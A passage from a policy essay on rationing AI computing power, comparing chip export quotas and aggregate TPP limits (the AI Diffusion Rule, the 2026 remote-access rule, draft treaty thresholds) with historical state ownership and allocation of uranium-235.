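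A company buys two dies, each with a TPP of 3,000, and has a packaging firm join them into one processor with a TPP of 6,000. Both dies were private property when they arrived, but the finished processor belongs to the state. If the packaging firm held the dies as security for its unpaid bill, a clause like the one from 1946 would remove that interest too.

TPP adds up, so uncontrolled parts can combine into a controlled product. This cannot happen with enrichment, because a mixture is never more enriched than its most enriched ingredient.

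AMD's MI325X contains eight compute dies and has a TPP of 20,918, or about 2,615 per die. A state could take title to the finished processor when the packaging firm completes it, but eight loose dies with the same total computing power would remain privately owned.

Performance density solves this problem better than TPP, since it is a ratio. If each of the two dies has an area of 600 square millimetres, its density is 5, and the joined processor has the same density:

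(3,000 + 3,000) / (600 + 600) = 5

A class defined only by density would therefore treat the parts and the whole alike. It would also cover small, efficient chips in ordinary devices as manufacturing improved. Neither density nor TPP would account for chips that their owner connects by cable inside a server. Eight processors with a TPP of 3,000 each have a combined TPP of 24,000, even though they remain separate chips.

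### The wider comparison with uranium

Writers who compare computing power with uranium are mostly interested in international control. Their arguments are also relevant to state ownership, because they address whether chips can serve the same function in AI policy as fissile material does in nuclear policy.

In their appendix on the nuclear analogy, Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in the nearly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, and they partly credit nuclear regulation. They acknowledge that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal procurement networks, but still consider the system a proof of concept for governing a sought-after technology worldwide. The United States required state ownership of fissile material for only 18 of those years. For the rest, American companies could own it under licence, so this history is better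 evidence for licensing, record-keeping and inspections than for state ownership.

They are less confident that controls on computing power can last. They write that as algorithms and hardware improve, abilities that only a few rich developers have at first spread to people with less computing power. Controls may then delay others from gaining an ability but not prevent it permanently. A temporary delay can be very valuable, but it is a weak reason for permanent state ownership.

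AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the analogy between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has far more uses, and governments cannot withhold any of its inputs as they do plutonium and enriched uranium. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

The strongest of these objections to state ownership is that AI chips have a wide range of uses. When Congress took title to fissionable material in 1946, there was almost no civilian nuclear industry to disrupt, and Congress gave up title once that industry was growing. AI chips already support a large industry, so Johnson's reason for ending state ownership would apply from the start.

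The claim that no input can be withheld goes too far, since the commentary itself describes how advanced chips depend on TSMC and how TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Large-scale smuggling and China's incentive to catch up, which the commentary also describes, show that control is leaky and may be temporary, but nuclear controls leaked too. Uranium ore is also fairly common while enrichment plants are scarce, much as silicon is common while advanced chip factories are scarce. The commentary is more convincing when it notes that a trained model is software, because a state that owned every advanced chip could still lose control of a model trained on one and copied elsewhere.

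The strategic value of AI chips rises gradually with performance, which makes any one boundary for state ownership harder to justify. A chip just below the threshold is almost as useful as one just above it, so the state would take one owner's chips and leave another's nearly identical chips alone. A licensing rule has the same problem at its threshold, but it takes less from the people it affects.

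Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept more of the comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few actors have the computing power to build advanced models. But they argue that nuclear policy benefits from a clear line between civilian and military activity, because a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. They see no similar line between a model that helps chemists design medicines and one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent.

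They overstate how clearly peaceful and military nuclear work can be separated when they say those two processes have no peaceful purpose. Many civilian research reactors have run on uranium enriched above 90%. The contrast with AI chips is still largely right, and it matters for ownership because the Commission could decide which applicants should have material partly from what they planned to build with it. A government that leased out chips would learn less from an applicant's plan to train a general-purpose model.

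Klyman and Piliero also stress that private companies lead AI development, reporting that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In 1946 the US government ran the plants, employed the specialists and held the material, so the title clause mostly confirmed a monopoly it already had. A chip law would have to create a monopoly by buying out private companies or taking their property.

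They want policymakers to focus on norms for responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock down AI development. They accept that a regime might aim to control who can build the most advanced models, but they think it would be nearly impossible to stop such models from spreading or being misused once they exist. One of their precedents for limiting behaviour is the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but left each navy free to improve its ships. They argue that such agreements last better as technology changes. A rule of that kind must define the forbidden conduct, which can be difficult, but faster chips would not make the definition obsolete.

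## Allocating computing power by quota

To ration something, a government needs a unit that officials can count and add up, and whose meaning stays the same from year to year. The kilogram worked well for uranium-235. For chips, US officials have mostly used aggregate TPP, the summed total processing performance of every chip in a group. It is much less clear whether that sum measures what the holder can do with the chips.

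### Uranium-235 by weight

The 1954 Act required the President to decide in writing, at least once a year, how much special nuclear material the Atomic Energy Commission would produce and how much of it the Commission could distribute. President Eisenhower had already set aside 200 kilograms of uranium-235 for research reactors abroad when, in February 1956, he released another 40,000 kilograms for civilian use. Half was for lease to American users, mainly for power reactors, and half was for other countries. In July 1957 he added 59,800 kilograms, which made the total

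200 + 40,000 + 59,800 = 100,000 kilograms

divided equally between home and abroad.

These amounts need no conversion. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram in storage since 1956 has lost less than a tenth of a milligram. If every atom in it splits, it releases about 23 million kilowatt-hours of heat, as it would have in 1956. Power plants already convert about a third of that heat into electricity, so better turbines could at most triple the output.

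However, weight alone does not determine how the material can be used. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 could be contained in 250 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4% enrichment or 11 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at 90%. Agreements with individual countries therefore also specified an enrichment level. Under the first, signed in 1955, Turkey could hold up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%, plus some extra fuel while used elements cooled. At 20% enrichment, 6 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 30 kilograms of uranium, almost exactly the amount Hafstad's formula would have allowed.

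### The country caps of 2025

The most ambitious American plan to ration computing power was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes it as a "global rationing system" and compares it to the one the Allies ran in the First World War. Eighteen allied countries and territories could buy AI chips without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused, and all other countries, including India and Poland, had a cap on their purchases.

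The default cap was 790 million TPP per country, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and a government that made satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much. The cap ran through 2027. India had the same default as Israel, although India has well over a hundred times as many people.

Small orders were exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient in a calendar year. These odd-looking numbers make more sense when divided by the H100's score:

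790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900

26,900,000 / 15,824 ≈ 1,700

BIS apparently started with round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains that BIS used TPP to account for differences between chips.

The caps were looser than they looked. Exempt orders did not count towards them, so ten buyers in one country, each ordering the maximum exempt amount in 2025, 2026 and 2027, could together have imported 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole cap. Large cloud companies with a special authorization were also outside the caps. A company headquartered in a capped country could apply for a separate allowance of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. At the H100's score, that is roughly 5.1 billion TPP, or 6.4 times a country's default cap.

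Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at an advisory firm, told Khaleej Times that the caps were meant to push companies into applying for such authorizations, which would show US officials who was using the chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that the rule had left companies without an authorization racing other importers for the rest of the national quota.

The Diffusion Rule was never put into practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that on 13 May BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A new rule formally rescinded it only in November 2026 and, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, states that the old one "has never been enforced". The Diffusion Rule is therefore good evidence of how officials would design a quota, but it doesn't show how one would work.

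Parts of the design survived. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has applied many of the same security and customer-screening conditions through individual licences and agreements with particular governments.

### Quotas set as shares

The Diffusion Rule also rationed by percentage. Under the conditions that CustomsMobile still reproduced in August 2026, a company with a worldwide authorization could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The November 2026 rule removed this programme. Unlike a fixed total, a percentage limit does not need revising as chips improve, because the permitted amount grows with the company's total.

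A share still depends on how officials score the chips. Suppose a company has 75,000 B300s in the United States and 25,000 H100s abroad. If officials use TPP and score the B300 at 60,000, about 8% of the company's computing power is abroad. If they use speed at 16-bit arithmetic, where the B300's lead is smaller, the foreign share is about 13%. The company would therefore meet a 10% limit on foreign computing power if officials used TPP, but exceed it if they used 16-bit speed.

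The January 2026 rule limits a product's shipments to China to half of its American shipments. This avoids the problem because officials count identical chips and don't need a score. But the rule does not set a fixed amount of computing power for China. If American customers buy twice as many H200s, the exporter may ship twice as many to China.

### Tiers counted in GB300s

In March 2026 the Commerce Department was working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Its tiers were reportedly based on the number of units of a named product, Nvidia's GB300, which is built around the B300. Purchases of up to 1,000 units would have faced a fairly simple review. For more than 200,000 units going to one company in one country, the host government would have had to make commitments on security and investment in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access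 to remote AI servers* says the department dropped the plan a little over a week after announcing it, because of opposition from the American AI industry.

A quota of 1,000 named chips is easier to picture than its equivalent of 60 million TPP (at 60,000 each), but the chip's name can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses "GB300" for a module that combines one general-purpose processor with two B300s, so 1,000 GB300s could mean 1,000 or 2,000 B300s. Each B300 also contains two dies. In March 2025 Nvidia said it would start counting each die as a GPU and named a planned 72-processor rack "NVL144" accordingly, then went back to "NVL72" the following January. These changes would have halved or doubled the computing power allowed under a quota written in GPUs.

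Buyers of AMD or Google chips would also have needed a way to convert them into equivalents of the named chip, and the obvious measure is TPP, so a quota counted in a named chip would still depend on a performance measure.

### The limit of 12 million

The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets its threshold in aggregate TPP, though it is not strictly a quota. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a supplier needs a licence to ship covered chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

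National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the sum, which is simple addition:

aggregate TPP = (number of chips of type 1 × their TPP) + (number of type 2 × their TPP) + …

If a data centre rents a Chinese company 300 H100s and 100 B300s, the total is

300 × 15,824 + 100 × 60,000 = 10,747,200

and no licence is necessary under this section. Another 21 B300s would take it past 12 million.

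The total counts only the computing power that the listed companies can access, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay under the limit. The regulation uses the plural "companies", which suggests adding all such customers together, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese firms rent 700 H100s each, the site provides 22 million TPP on the first approach and 11 million per customer on the second, so a cautious operator would calculate both.

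The quota counts only chips covered by the definition in 3A090, so any gap in that definition is also a gap in the quota. For example, 10,000 H20s apparently add nothing to the total because the H20 falls just outside the definition, although their combined TPP is almost 24 million.

Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is based somewhere unrestricted but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that later starts providing access above the limit also needs authorization, even if someone else imported the chips.

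The limit has one large geographical gap. Chips in a data centre inside the United States have not been exported, so those that a Chinese company rents there do not count towards the limit. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) predicts that BIS will clarify this.

### When two data centres count as one

An operator could try to stay below 12 million TPP by splitting its chips between sites. The rule therefore adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which, in Katten's summary, share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be physical or digital. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that a cloud service spread over many locations can still exceed the limit.

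Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Germany and 500 in Japan from the same provider. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP. If the provider runs them as one pool, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which requires a licence. If it runs them separately, neither site exceeds the limit. The chips and the customer are the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to study the network and its software to tell them apart.

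A harder case is a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and joins them with its own software, for a total of 111 million TPP. The sites might well count as linked, since they would be working as one. But the supplier's duty depends on what it knows, and each provider would see only a tenth of the arrangement. Training methods that need little communication between sites have made this more practical.

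Under a second test, BIS now reads a 2023 control as covering any data centre where a listed company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The two tests cover different customers. A company that rents 300 of the 500 H100s at a small site has 60% of the capacity but uses under 5 million TPP. A company that rents 40,000 of 100,000 H100s has only 40% of the capacity but uses more than 600 million TPP. According to National Law Review, BIS maintains that the 2023 control has always had this meaning, which surprised companies that had relied on renting being legal.

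### The exemption for recommendations

Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to run systems that select which products or posts to show each user. The November rule exempts any amount of computing power that a data centre provides solely for such a "commercial recommender system", if the supplier reports the details to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

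The same H200 can rank videos and later train a language model, so this exemption depends entirely on use. BIS tried to make it strict by requiring that the system be designed and used exclusively for recommendations. The supplier must report the aggregate TPP, the customer and the checks it made. But inspectors cannot confirm the use by counting chips, and the amount of exempt computing power could be large, because companies with hundreds of millions of users need a great deal of it for recommendations.

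The text is also inconsistent. Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption. The firm recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### How many chips is that?

At a TPP of 15,824 each, 758 H100s total just under the 12 million limit, and the 759th exceeds it. National Law Review uses a TPP of 15,832, based on a slightly less rounded speed, and reaches the limit at 758 chips. A difference of one chip is too small to matter for policy, but it shows that rounding can change how many chips fit within a quota.

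The discrepancy matters more with the B300. At 60,000 TPP per chip, the value implied by Nvidia's highest figure, exactly 200 chips fit within the limit. The number rises to 214 at Del Sozzo and colleagues' 56,000 and to 222 at National Law Review's 54,000. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72. Three racks come to 11.7 million TPP on the lowest figure and 13 million on the highest, so whether a customer can rent a third rack depends on which of Nvidia's published figures is used. Under BIS's instruction to use the highest value that the maker claims, the third rack would exceed the limit.

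The small-order exemption in the Diffusion Rule was more than twice as high, at 26.9 million TPP, but it limited what one recipient could import in a year, while the new limit applies to what a customer can use at one time. A buyer that imported the full exempt amount every year for three years would have owned 80.7 million TPP.

Neither limits how long the customer uses it. TPP is a rate, so a company that rents 758 H100s for a year gets twelve times as much computing as one that rents them for a month. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, on chips with the H100's arithmetic speed. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s could supply that in

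2,800,000 / 758 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months. ChinaTalk calls the threshold "a very small cluster's worth of compute", and by 2026 standards it is. A patient company could still use it to train a model that was among the best openly available ones two years earlier.

It is unclear whether the limit will hold in practice. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who welcomes the limit but says it is "all going to come down to enforcement". He also recalls that the Commerce Department considered regulating computing power in the mid-2000s, but its own lawyers concluded that it had no authority to do so. A court may reach the same conclusion about this limit.

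### A fixed total in a changing market

As chips get faster, an aggregate limit works better than a threshold on single chips. A new chip with twice the TPP uses twice as much of the quota, so the quota allows fewer chips but the same total computing power.

| Limit (TPP) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Typical successor, about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790 million | 158,253 | 49,924 | 13,166 | 1,165 |
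| 12 million | 2,403 | 758 | 200 | 17 |

The last column assumes that chips become 11.3 times as fast in five years, the average for Nvidia's data-centre products since 2007. If that continues, by about 2030 the November limit will cover roughly a quarter of one rack. Customers with no interest in building a leading model would then need licences, and BIS would have to handle many more applications than the extra hundred or so a year that ChinaTalk says it expects.

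Meanwhile, better algorithms would make those 17 chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, 12 million TPP in five years would be equivalent to about 137,000 H100s today. If it halves every 16 months, the figure is about 10,000. The limit would therefore become too strict for ordinary business and too lax for the most serious risks, and raising it to help businesses would make it even less effective against those risks.

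### What equal totals can do

Two customers with the same aggregate TPP may have quite different machines. The table shows how many of each chip fit within 12 million TPP and what the buyer gets.

| Chip | Number | 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 750 | 2,539 | 61 |
| H200 | 758 | 750 | 3,638 | 107 |
| MI325X | 573 | 749 | 3,438 | 147 |
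| B300 | 200 | 450 | 1,600 | 58 |

For the same quota, a buyer gets 43% more memory bandwidth from H200s than from H100s. B300s provide 40% less 16-bit speed than any of the other chips, because the quota counts 4-bit arithmetic whether or not the buyer wants it. For a developer with a fixed quota and plenty of money, the older H200 could be the better chip.

The B300s have advantages that the table leaves out. Nvidia connects 72 of them in a rack with very fast links, whereas most H100s have such links only to the seven others in the same server. A training job on 200 chips also wastes less time on coordination than one on 758. TPP also omits these advantages, so the two errors partly cancel for some work but not for other work.

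Adding up different kinds of chip causes a further problem. Suppose a company has 500 H100s and 500 A100s, for a total of about 10.4 million TPP. If its software divides each step of a job equally, the H100s finish early and wait, and the whole group works only as fast as 1,000 A100s:

1,000 × 4,992 = 4,992,000

That is less than half the official total. Good engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the H100s larger shares of the work. This is harder if the chips come from different makers. China is planning to link underused data centres into a national network. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies delays between distant sites and a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware with incompatible software as obstacles.

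ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, although in April it put the share at more than a third, so even this figure is uncertain. The rented chips sit in much larger clusters than China's domestic chips, so their share rises to a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, if one counts only computing power that could train the most advanced models. Uranium analysts also disagree about how much a country has, but once they agree on the mass and enrichment, they do not need a second estimate of how much of it can be used together.

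### Treaty limits in H100-equivalents

Proposals for international agreements tend to measure computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing aggregate TPP by about 15,824. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would require any group of connected AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used.

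In TPP the limit is

16 × 15,824 = 253,184

or about a forty-seventh of the American limit of 2026. The two have different purposes. BIS wants to restrict certain foreign companies' access to large amounts of computing power, while the draft treaty would keep even modest clusters, in every country, from training dangerous models in secret.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tentatively suggest a still lower number. They would make it illegal to have more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. How much computing power this allows depends heavily on which chip they mean. Eight H200s have half the TPP of the draft treaty's limit, but eight B200s, which Nvidia announced in 2024, exceed the limit with a TPP of 288,000.

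Small limits become outdated quickly as chips improve. The allowance of sixteen H100s is enough for two ordinary servers, but four B300s nearly reach it, and a single eight-chip B300 server has almost twice the permitted computing power. At the average rate of improvement, a typical new data-centre chip would exceed the limit by itself about three years after the B300, so the treaty's rule for clusters would then apply to individual chips.

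The draft expects that its thresholds will need to change and lets the treaty's technical body revise them. It also restricts research into more efficient ways of training models, which is much more drastic but addresses the reason the thresholds need revising. If algorithms stopped improving, 16 H100-equivalents would be about as dangerous in 2035 as in 2025, and governments would only have to keep track of faster chips. It is unclear whether governments could enforce a restriction on research, but they could still count chips.

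### Is a rough unit good enough?

Governments have rationed complicated machines by a crude measure before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Designers put as much fighting power as they could into each ton, much as Nvidia did with the H20, and a ton of warship was more powerful in 1935 than in 1922. The signatories still scrapped dozens of ships and mostly kept to the battleship totals for over a decade. The system ended after Japan rejected its ratio, a dispute over each country's share rather than the use of tonnage as the measure.

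This is encouraging for aggregate TPP. A limit on total TPP also removes much of the benefit of compliant variants, provided the variants count towards the total. If Nvidia halves a chip's TPP, a customer with a fixed quota can have twice as many, and neither Nvidia nor the customer gains anything on that measure. Errors in the measure are tolerable when the limit is coarse. If a limit of 12 million TPP is wrong by a factor of two, it is really 379 or 1,516 H100s, while the Chinese companies that BIS is most concerned about use tens or hundreds of thousands.

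The errors are systematic, though, because customers would choose whatever hardware gave them the most of what the quota ignored. If the quota covered the H20, 5,067 of them would fit within 12 million TPP. Together they would have the same 16-bit speed as 758 H100s and eight times the memory bandwidth. That difference is too large to ignore for anyone who wants to limit the running of models. Officials could ration memory bandwidth separately, but they would have to keep a second set of accounts.

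Naval tonnage was also easier to limit by quota because battleships took years to build and lasted for decades, so quotas and fleets changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. A chip allowance agreed at a summit could be badly out of date by the time every parliament had ratified it.

A rough unit is least suitable for a quota that holders rely on. If the Diffusion Rule had gone ahead and BIS had later stopped counting 4-bit arithmetic, the B300's score would have dropped from 60,000 to around 40,000. A country that had already filled its 790 million TPP with H100s would have gained nothing, while one that had waited could have bought 50% more B300s, a difference of thousands of chips. The change would have been sensible as a technical correction, but it would also have favored one country's allowance over another's, which no correction to the measurement of uranium-235 has ever done.

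One way to reduce the problem is to define the unit once, for example as 16-bit operations per second, and revise only the limits. Quota holders could then see that a smaller ration was a policy decision and argue about it openly. But a 16-bit unit would not count faster work done at 4 bits, and somebody would build a chip to exploit this.
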